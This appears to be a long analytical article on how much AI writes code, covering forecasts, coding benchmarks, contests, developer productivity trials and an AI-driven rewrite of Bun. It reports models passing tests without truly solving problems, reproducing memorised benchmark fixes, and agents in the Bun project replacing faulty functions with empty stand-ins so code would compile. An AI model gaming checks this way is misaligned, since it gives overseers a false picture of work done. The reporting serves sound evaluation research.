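The AI drafted 90% of the merged lines and saved 27% of the time. The programmer spent six of the eight hours deciding and checking. One such decision was whether a customer who had paid partly with a gift card should get cash back, and the answer might take up a single line of code. Field studies are needed to find out whether real programmers save this much time.

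Measuring AI's share of lines also rewards long-winded code. If an AI writes 200 lines where a good programmer would have written 50, its share goes up and the program gets harder to maintain. A person who improves the program by deleting 300 lines adds nothing to the human count. The measure can also understate what an AI did, because an AI that searches a large program for hours and finds a one-character fault gets credit for only one line.

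Google says its engineers review the AI-generated code, so the rise from 25% to 75% still suggests that they came to accept far more of it. Better models could explain this, but so could managers pushing staff to use the tools. Finding out whether AI codes as well as those engineers requires giving both the same task, as programming tests try to do.

### How far to trust an interested forecaster

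Sequoia and Amodei both stood to gain if people believed them. Huang and Grady mention that Sequoia had already invested in generative AI and end their essay by inviting founders to email them. The Decoder reported that the firm wanted to expand those investments. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) described Anthropic as a $183 billion startup. The company sells coding models, largely to other businesses, and a customer who expects AI to write nearly all code within a year has a good reason to sign a contract now. Amodei also used his appearance at the Council to argue for export controls on advanced chips, and the case for those is stronger if AI is about to become very powerful.

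None of this shows that either forecast was dishonest. People who believe in a technology tend to invest in it or start companies to build it, so the belief may well have come before the financial interest.

They also knew things outsiders didn't. A company head sees models before their release and can watch staff use them. Amodei says he and his future co-founders predicted the effect of larger models when training one cost $1,000 or $10,000. In 2025, an outsider who knew only Google's 25% figure would have had little reason to expect Anthropic's share to rise from low single digits to over 80% in a little over a year.

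But Amodei himself described some limits of inside knowledge. He told the Council that developers don't know what a model can do until a million people have used it. He told Patel that AI in general had progressed about as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. Someone whose forecasts of the general trend are off by a year or two can't reliably pick a three-month window for one part of it. Early access to Claude also doesn't help much in predicting how quickly a business such as an insurance company will change the way it writes software.

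Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a forecaster's motive should count. Suppose an outsider gives a forecast a 20% chance of coming true, which is odds of 1:4, and then a company head announces that it will happen. The outsider thinks the company head would say so with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.45 if it weren't, since the announcement is good for business either way. The announcement is twice as likely if the forecast is true, so the odds double to 2:4, a probability of 33%. If the speaker were instead an engineer with the same information and nothing to gain, who would say it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.09 if it weren't, the odds would rise tenfold to 10:4, or 71%. A forecaster who would make the same announcement whether or not it were true gives the outsider no information, however much the forecaster knows.

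It is hard to estimate how often someone would make a claim even if it were false, but one clue is whether they ever say things against their own interests. In its 2023 follow-up, Sequoia Capital reported that only 14% of the median generative AI app's monthly users used it on a given day, against 85% for WhatsApp, and concluded that people weren't finding enough value in these products to use them daily. An investor in such products has little reason to invent that. Sequoia's admission that it had underestimated the speed of progress is weaker evidence of candour, because saying so also helps to sell the next investment.

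Interested parties don't always forecast too early. Sequoia's 2025 entry for code was about right. Amodei also had something to lose, since anyone can check a forecast with a six-month deadline, and he joked at the Council that if progress stopped, people might spend ten years laughing at him. A listener at the time could have made his forecast look much better by applying it only to companies like Anthropic, where his information came from, and adding a year or two for the usual error in his timing. AI's share of code at those companies would then reach 90% between the middle of 2026 and the autumn of 2027, which is consistent with the figures from Google and Anthropic.

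## Programming tests and contests

Programming tests avoid the counting problems of company figures, because every entrant gets the same task and a computer marks the answers. In 2021 OpenAI's coding model solved 28.8% of a set of short exercises on its first attempt, and by 2026 AI systems were beating world-class contestants. However, some of the best-known tests have no human scores for comparison, and OpenAI found that many tasks in two of them were faulty.

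### HumanEval

In 2021, OpenAI made HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to test Codex, a language model that it had trained further on public Python code. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because the training data already contained solutions to many published ones (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). Dario Amodei, a co-author, worked on the paper before he left OpenAI.

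Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. Codex had a 90% chance of correctly writing a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. Its chance was 17% for adding up the odd numbers in a list's even positions, and 0.5% for undoing a simple cipher that rotates characters in groups of three.

A computer then runs the function on an average of 7.7 tests, and the function has to pass them all. Before this, researchers mostly measured how closely generated code resembled a reference solution. This works badly because two programs can look different and do the same thing, while one wrong character can break a program that looks correct. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did.

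Codex scored 28.8% on HumanEval, while GPT-3 scored 0%. The test has no human score for comparison. Chen and colleagues say only that some of the problems are about as hard as simple software interview questions.

### One attempt or a hundred

Codex's score rose to 70.2% when it made 100 attempts at each problem and one correct attempt was enough. This measure is called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

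To estimate it, testers let the model make *n* attempts at a problem and count the number *c* that pass. They then work out what would happen if they drew *k* of those attempts at random. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to draw them, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those draws contain only failures. The share of draws with at least one success is therefore

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The benchmark score is the average of this figure over all problems. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and three pass. For *k* = 1, the result is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For *k* = 5, there are 252 possible draws of five attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

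Chen and colleagues avoid the simpler method of calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ from the 30% success rate, which gives 83%, because its scores are too low on average. The success rate in ten attempts is sometimes too high and sometimes too low by luck, and these errors don't cancel out when testers raise the failure rate to the fifth power. The formula with draws is right on average.

Pass@1 is the figure that matters for users who can't check the answers. A 92% chance that at least one of five programs is correct helps only users who can tell which one it is. Anyone else has to pick one, and a random pick has a 30% chance of being right.

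The model can help a little with the choice. Chen and colleagues trained another version of Codex on correct, self-contained functions, and it solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when they used the tests to choose the answer, but only 44.5% when they chose the answer with the highest average probability per token, according to the model. Choosing by probability therefore gave about a sixth of the improvement that choosing with the tests did.

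Two very different models can also both have a pass@1 of 30%. One might have a 30% chance of solving each problem, while the other always solves the same 30% of problems and never solves the rest. Extra attempts help only the first. The second is more useful to someone who can't check its answers, provided they know which kinds of problem it can solve.

### AlphaCode and the contest field

DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first system to compete on roughly equal terms with human contestants. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, tested it on contests from Codeforces, a website where tens of thousands of people enter weekly programming competitions. Contestants typically have about three hours to solve five to ten problems.

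In one Codeforces problem of medium difficulty, a program receives two strings of letters and must decide whether someone could produce the second by typing the first, pressing Backspace instead of any letters they choose. Typing "ababa" this way can produce "ba" but not "bb". The strings can be 100,000 letters long and the program has two seconds, so it can't try every combination. Hidden tests check both the answers and the speed.

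AlphaCode relied on making many attempts at each problem. In DeepMind's own tests, it wrote up to a million programs per problem and ran them on the examples in the problem statement, which eliminated more than 99% but still left thousands. It ran the remaining programs on further inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and submitted one from each of the largest groups, up to a limit of ten. The idea was that correct programs would all give the same outputs, while wrong ones would vary. With 1,000 programs per problem, this method solved 21.0% of the problems in one of DeepMind's test sets, and with a million it solved 34.2%.

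AlphaCode beat an average of 45.7% of contestants across ten contests in December 2021, ranging from about 79% in its best contest to 26% in its worst. Li and colleagues simulated the contests after they had taken place, so they had to estimate the time penalties.

Li and colleagues also report that AlphaCode's estimated rating was higher than those of 72% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. The same performance was slightly below the median when compared with the entrants in each contest. Li and colleagues suggest that strong programmers enter more often, which makes the field in any one contest stronger than the list of active users.

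### SWE-bench

A contest problem states everything the programmer needs to know. SWE-bench, which came out in 2023, uses problems from real software. Each one starts from an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) that somebody had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue.

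OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that two sets of tests check the model's fix. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which catches fixes that break something else. The model doesn't see either set.

When the benchmark appeared in October 2023, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and released 500 that seemed clear and fair as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on this set rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

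The first and last of these scores come from different sets of problems, so some of the rise could have come from OpenAI removing bad problems, but it can't be much. OpenAI kept 29% of the problems it reviewed. If the reviewed problems were typical of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI had kept every one that Claude 2 resolved, Claude 2's score would still have been below 7%.

SWE-bench also has no measured human score. Somebody fixed every issue, but a human score on the same task would probably be below 100%. The people who fixed the issues often knew the project well and could discuss the problem with its maintainers, and the tests came from the same set of changes as the repair. Another good programmer who had only the text of the issue would fail some of those tests. The tests also don't measure whether a project's maintainers would accept the AI's repairs.

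### Training on answers that a computer can check

One reason for such rapid progress is that developers can also use tests in training, as a verifiable reward. They do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores of its own attempts instead of from examples to imitate. A simple version works like this:

1. The training software gives the model a problem that comes with tests.
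2. The model writes several programs, which differ because its choice of each token is partly random.
3. The software runs each program and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The software subtracts the average reward for that problem from each program's reward.
5. It adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens in programs with a positive result more likely, and the tokens in programs with a negative result less likely.
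6. It moves on to the next problem, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Suppose two programs out of eight pass. The average reward is 0.25, so the two passing programs get 0.75 each and the other six get −0.25. The model becomes more likely to write programs like the two that passed. But if all eight fail, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens often with hard problems. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the eight passes is about 8%, compared with 90% if each attempt has a 25% chance.

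The method therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve occasionally, and makes it solve them regularly. It raises pass@1 towards the previous pass@*k*, which is what a user who can't check the answers needs.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes how Nvidia combined this method with others. A small Nvidia model learned first from AI-generated worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning, with 22,000 selected problems. This training raised its score on the problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) from 130 points to 291. During the test, a procedure in which the model wrote, evaluated and revised many solutions to each problem added slightly more than the training had, bringing the score to 468, enough for a gold medal.

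Training a model this way on lyrics is much harder, because the rewards have to come from listeners or from a second model that imitates their judgments. With a second model, the lyric model may learn to use whatever phrases the second model overrates. A computer can count syllables and check most rhymes, so those could earn a verifiable reward, but many songs that rhyme are still bad.

Even for code, the reward covers only what the tests check. A program that passes gets the full reward even if nobody else could understand it. This doesn't matter in a contest, but it matters a great deal when other people have to maintain the program.

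### The contests of 2025 and 2026

Contests allow a more direct comparison with people than HumanEval or SWE-bench, because humans attempt the same new problems under the same time limit. The IOI is for secondary-school students, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three. ICPC reports that 60,948 students competed in the current contest year, and teams from up to 140 universities go through to the final. The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan bring together a dozen of the world's best individual contestants.

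AI progressed quickly at the IOI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile in 2024, just short of a bronze medal, and in the 98th in 2025, when only five of the 330 human contestants beat it. Since then, AI systems have outscored the best human entrants in all three contests:

| Contest | AI system | AI's result | Best human result |
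|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC final, 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| AtCoder finals, algorithm division, 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
| IOI, 2026 | Nvidia | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 points |

At the ICPC final, GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems and an experimental OpenAI model solved the last one. OpenAI says it trained neither model specifically for the contest.

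The AtCoder finals have two divisions. In the algorithm division, programs must compute exact answers efficiently. In the heuristic division, contestants find the best solution they can to an open-ended problem. OpenAI's model came second in the heuristic division in 2025, but Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) says the company's models weren't good enough to enter the algorithm division. In 2026 OpenAI won both divisions, although the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem intended to favour people. Przemysław Dębiak, who had beaten OpenAI's model in 2025, guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the 2026 model's score.

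In the algorithm division the AI solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. After two hours it had failed several times at two of the problems, and it took about three hours to solve the first of them. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, said the system could not have solved most of the five problems six months earlier.

The IOI result comes from Nvidia's own paper. Ginsburg reports that the system ran during the 2026 contest under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) gives the same top human score as the paper, 498.27, from a field of nearly 400. Nvidia built the system specially for the competition, unlike the general models OpenAI used at the ICPC.

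The two sides had the same time but not the same resources, since an AI system can work on many solutions at once. The number of attempts affects the score a good deal. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that another small Nvidia model scored 439.28 points on the 2025 IOI problems, about one point above the gold-medal line, with a limit of 2,000 generated answers. With a limit of 5,000, it scored 507.66. The difference matters to anyone who has to pay for the computing, though not to someone asking only whether AI can do the task at all.

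Contest judges also give feedback that most users can't. On the hardest ICPC problem, the judge rejected eight programs from OpenAI's experimental model before accepting the ninth. Human teams get the same feedback, so the contest is fair, but a user who took the model's first program would have got a wrong one.

Understanding AI says the 2026 AtCoder finals were probably the last time people had a realistic chance of beating the top AI models in a programming contest. The next ICPC final, due in Dubai in November 2026, will be an early test of that prediction.

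### When the tests are wrong

In February 2026, OpenAI, the best-known supporter of SWE-bench Verified, advised developers to stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, almost all of two kinds.

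In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. In one, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the issue, so a programmer who fixed the problem with a function of any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the issue. One repair in the mathematics package SymPy had resolved three separate issues, and its tests covered all three, but the model was given the description of only one.

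These faults lower the scores of capable models. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every other problem but couldn't guess what the faulty tests required would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room for genuine improvement.

But a model can also pass a faulty test if it has seen the answer. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the SWE-bench problems in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of the original human fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Gemini did this for one problem when given only its identification number. This is called contamination, and it is hard to avoid when the problems come from popular public projects.

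Contamination and overly strict tests make each other worse. If a test requires one particular function name, a capable model that has never seen the repair will fail, while a less capable model may pass because it remembers the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a setting that the issue didn't specify and the software version that introduced it. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months.

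The audit can't show how common faults are in the other 362 problems. OpenAI audited problems that its model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct answers. Tests that accept wrong answers are more likely to be among the problems that models usually pass. Li and colleagues had found that in older sets of contest problems, 30 to 60% of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. They added more tests to their own set and reduced this to 4%.

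OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review followed by a researcher's judgement found faults in 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%), while human engineers found them in 249 (34.1%). Both reviews looked closely only at tasks that an initial filter had flagged, so they may have missed other broken tasks.

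Others had found problems too. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the whole set by one person, who judged 15 to 24% of the tasks impossible to solve as written. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too easy to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

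The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top score means about 587 passes, but only 531 tasks were sound by the automated review, and only 482 by the engineers' count. So the top model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers were right.

Lenient tests can't account for all of those passes. The automated review classed only 4.1% of the tasks (about 30) as broken mainly because their tests checked too little, and the engineers classed 9.4% (about 69) that way. In the remaining passes, the model must have guessed unstated requirements or already known the answer, unless the reviewers were wrong to call the tasks broken. We can't tell whether the model's real ability is above or below 80.3% without examining each pass.

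### Which programmers AI has overtaken

The contest results are better evidence for comparing AI with people, because the problems were new and people attempted them too. On self-contained problems, AI has now beaten every group of people in these contests. AlphaCode ranked near the middle of the Codeforces field by the end of 2021. OpenAI beat the best university teams in 2025 and the AtCoder finalists in 2026, and Nvidia beat the best secondary-school students a few weeks later.

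None of these contests had a representative sample of working programmers. But very few professionals could beat the AtCoder finalists at this kind of problem, so AI has almost certainly overtaken the typical professional as well. Codex was already ahead of the average adult, who can't program, in 2021.

These results put AI at level 4 or above for contest problems on the Levels of AGI scale, which runs from unskilled to better than all humans. The AtCoder result is an argument for level 5, but it compares AI with only a dozen finalists in a single year. Neither level applies to programming in general. Sequoia's forecast for 2030 was about finished products, which contestants don't have to make. They also don't have to find out what a customer wants, work with a million lines of other people's code or keep a program running for ten years.

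## AI in working software projects

Changes to paid and maintained software have to satisfy the people who look after the code. Studies of this work disagree far more than contest results do. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, while developers at one company were producing twice as many changes in April 2026 as in early 2025. The studies measured different things, and AI tools improved between them.

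### A trial with experienced developers

Early trials timed people on set tasks. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex programming task and estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Set tasks are easy to time but may not resemble normal work.

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid 16 developers $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway on large open-source projects (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for an average of five years.

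Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. In the raw figures, the tasks with AI took 34% longer. By the developers' own forecasts, though, the coin had assigned slightly harder tasks to AI, and correcting for this brings the slowdown to 19%. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial only just rules out no effect. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the forecasts and the result were:

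| | Change in time with AI | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 37 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 48 |
| Measured | +19% | 71 |

After weeks of using AI, the developers still thought it had saved them time, when it had slowed them down. They could tell which tasks would be long, since their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged AI's effect. Surveys in which programmers report how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence.

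Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge. The trial was too small to establish any of these causes firmly.

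An invented example shows how they could combine. Suppose it takes five minutes to request and check a suggestion, and a good one saves ten minutes. If 44% are good, the average saving is 4.4 minutes, less than the five minutes spent on each suggestion. A newcomer to the project might need 20 minutes to write the same code, so the average saving would be 8.8 minutes and the AI would be worth using. This is why Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to small new projects or to people working on unfamiliar code.

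### The developers who wouldn't give up AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who had also been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

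The true saving is probably larger, because the trial missed some of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

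Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves eight of the 40 hours, or 20%. If the developer leaves out three of the four tasks where AI helps, the trial covers 28 hours of work, of which AI saves two, or 7%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum post, tries to correct for this with METR's data. The corrected estimate is a 20% speedup, compared with about 6% for the whole trial without the correction. The author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure, so 20% isn't a best guess.

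Agents also made it harder for developers to say how long a task took, because they could work on something else while the agent ran. METR considers its data very weak evidence for how much AI's effect has grown since early 2025 and is redesigning the study.

The first trial had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says they didn't submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% figure may therefore overstate the slowdown even for early 2025, although one participant's account can't show by how much.

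People turned down paid work to keep using AI, but that doesn't prove that it now saves a lot of time. The developers in the first trial also believed that AI saved them time, when it didn't. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, which is a good reason to prefer it even if it isn't faster.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Both trials measured people working with AI. METR also examined code that AI had written alone. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark to review 296 AI-written fixes for issues in the benchmark as they would review any contribution. The maintainers weren't told who had written the fixes. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and nearly all had passed the benchmark's automated tests.

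The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model whose fixes maintainers would merge 34% of the time scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests.

They gave three main reasons. Some fixes were badly written, for instance because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the program, and some passed the tests without properly solving the problem. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 4 Opus got barely more fixes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures concerned only code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's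 models.

Some of these reasons matter more to a user than others. A maintainer can ask the AI to tidy a clumsy fix, and it may succeed on the second attempt. A fix that passes the tests without solving the problem is worse, because a person has to notice the failure that the tests missed.

The comparison with people was unequal because each AI had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, while human contributors usually revise their work. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which real projects often require. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems and doesn't claim to have found a limit on what AI can do. The result shows how far test scores overstated the usefulness of the models in the study, but the newest of those is a year old, and the gap may be smaller for current models.

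The fixes in this study were small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR study looked at 18 tasks that averaged over 500 lines, but it tested only one model and used METR's own staff as reviewers. Becker and colleagues also mention preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the main functionality right in projects from their trial, but typically left out documentation and tests and broke style rules.

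When maintainers reviewed a small sample of failed fixes for METR, they found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit found many more such cases, but it covered only problems that its model kept failing. OpenAI explains that people wrote the tests to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution.

### Twice the changes, a third more releases

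Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues review before merging. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

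AI may not have caused all of this. To estimate its share, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. Busy developers also use AI more, so some of that later gain may not be due to AI. Estimates of the average effect across all months of use range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

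If developers work the same hours, 1.46 times as many pull requests means 32% less time on each. That is more than the 18% saving among the returning developers in METR's second trial, but within that estimate's confidence interval. The two results are therefore closer than "doubled" and "18%" suggest.

A target like this gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but He and colleagues found no sign that developers did so. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the numbers of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

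The effect on quality is harder to judge. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. They describe this as essentially flat, but the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become more common as a share of pull requests.

Meanwhile, people were checking less of the code. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. A steady merge rate is weaker evidence of quality if approval has become easier to get, and developers revert faulty code only when somebody notices the fault. The figures make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but the code could still be expensive to maintain in five years.

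AI made much less difference in older projects. When developers adopted AI, output rose by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the increase could be due to chance. This fits the METR trial, where developers worked on projects that were ten years old on average. The company paid for unlimited AI tools and encouraged people to use them, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

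A pull request isn't a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub through to the release of new versions. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. These are their estimates for people who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

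| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (sets of changes that a developer saves together) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. This is consistent with the doubling at the company. Both studies found a large rise in pull requests, but He and colleagues didn't measure anything after that stage. Before a release, people still have to review the changes, test them together and decide what is ready. At the company, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

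Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines AI's output with human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, let *x* be the amount of code, *h* the amount of human work and *y* the finished output, all relative to their levels before AI. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

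1/*y*³ = ½ × 1/*x*³ + ½ × 1/*h*³

If *x* rises to 2.8 and *h* stays at 1, *y* is 1.24. Even with unlimited code, *y* would be only 1.26. Once AI has made code plentiful, only changes to the human stages can raise output much further.

AI can also do some of the reviewing, as it did at the company. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with developers, found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulties caused by the extra code AI produces.

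Counting releases is an imperfect way to measure output because one release may contain ten changes and the next a hundred. A 30% increase in releases could therefore mean well over 30% more software. For this reason, Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps weren't very good or people hadn't found them yet. These figures exclude software that companies write for their own use.

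### Half a million lines in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project in which AI wrote almost all the code. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, and originally wrote it in the programming language Zig. It kept having memory errors, many of which another language, Rust, catches before a program runs. In May 2026 he used AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

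Sumner was the only engineer supervising the agents. They ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the work would have cost about $165,000 at the normal price. It went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and the model wrote the rules down in a guide.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial, then the other files, with up to 64 agents working at once. For each piece of code, two other agents looked for faults and another made the corrections.
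3. Agents worked through about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler had reported.
4. Agents ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until every test passed on all six platforms.

When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Once, when he asked for code that would compile, the agents made it compile by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He also read much of the new code next to the old.

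The existing tests made this possible on such a scale. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same tests worked on the new version. Willison points out that they could act as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any correct version of a program must pass. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million checks. The agents could use them to see exactly what was still broken, so Sumner didn't have to read a million lines to find out. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.

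The old program also helped, because it already defined how Bun should behave in every case. A new product starts with neither a program nor tests, and much of a developer's work is deciding what both should be. Sumner's project is therefore strong evidence about translating a well-tested program, but much weaker evidence about creating one.

Sumner reports 19 known regressions that even this test suite missed, meaning things that worked before the translation and then broke. The team has fixed all of them. One came from the difference between two commands that look almost identical. Zig's `assert` checks that a statement is true and always runs the code inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` removes the whole line from the version that users get. The affected line also updated a list of files, so that update stopped happening for users but still worked in the developers' test version. By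 July, Sumner had also counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixed.

Sumner has an interest in the result because Anthropic, which sells the model, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. His figure of three engineers for a year is a guess, and nobody ran that comparison. The new version is in real use, though. Sumner says Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison found evidence of this in his own copy.

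The result is still very different from that of METR's first trial, in which developers who knew their projects well lost time by using AI on two-hour tasks. Sumner had a model more than a year newer, far more computing power and a job that tests could check almost completely. Nobody has repeated the project without the tests or with an older model, so we can't say how much each of these contributed.

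### Helping, replacing on a task, replacing in the job

People use results like these to support three different claims: that AI helps a developer, that it replaces a developer on a task, and that it replaces a developer in the job.

AI now probably helps most developers, though the size of the gain is uncertain and there may be an exception for old, complicated code. It is also unclear who benefits most. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced programmers used AI most but that experienced ones got the productivity gains. He et al. found no significant differences between ranks of engineer, and the largest gain among managers, many of whom had written little code before.

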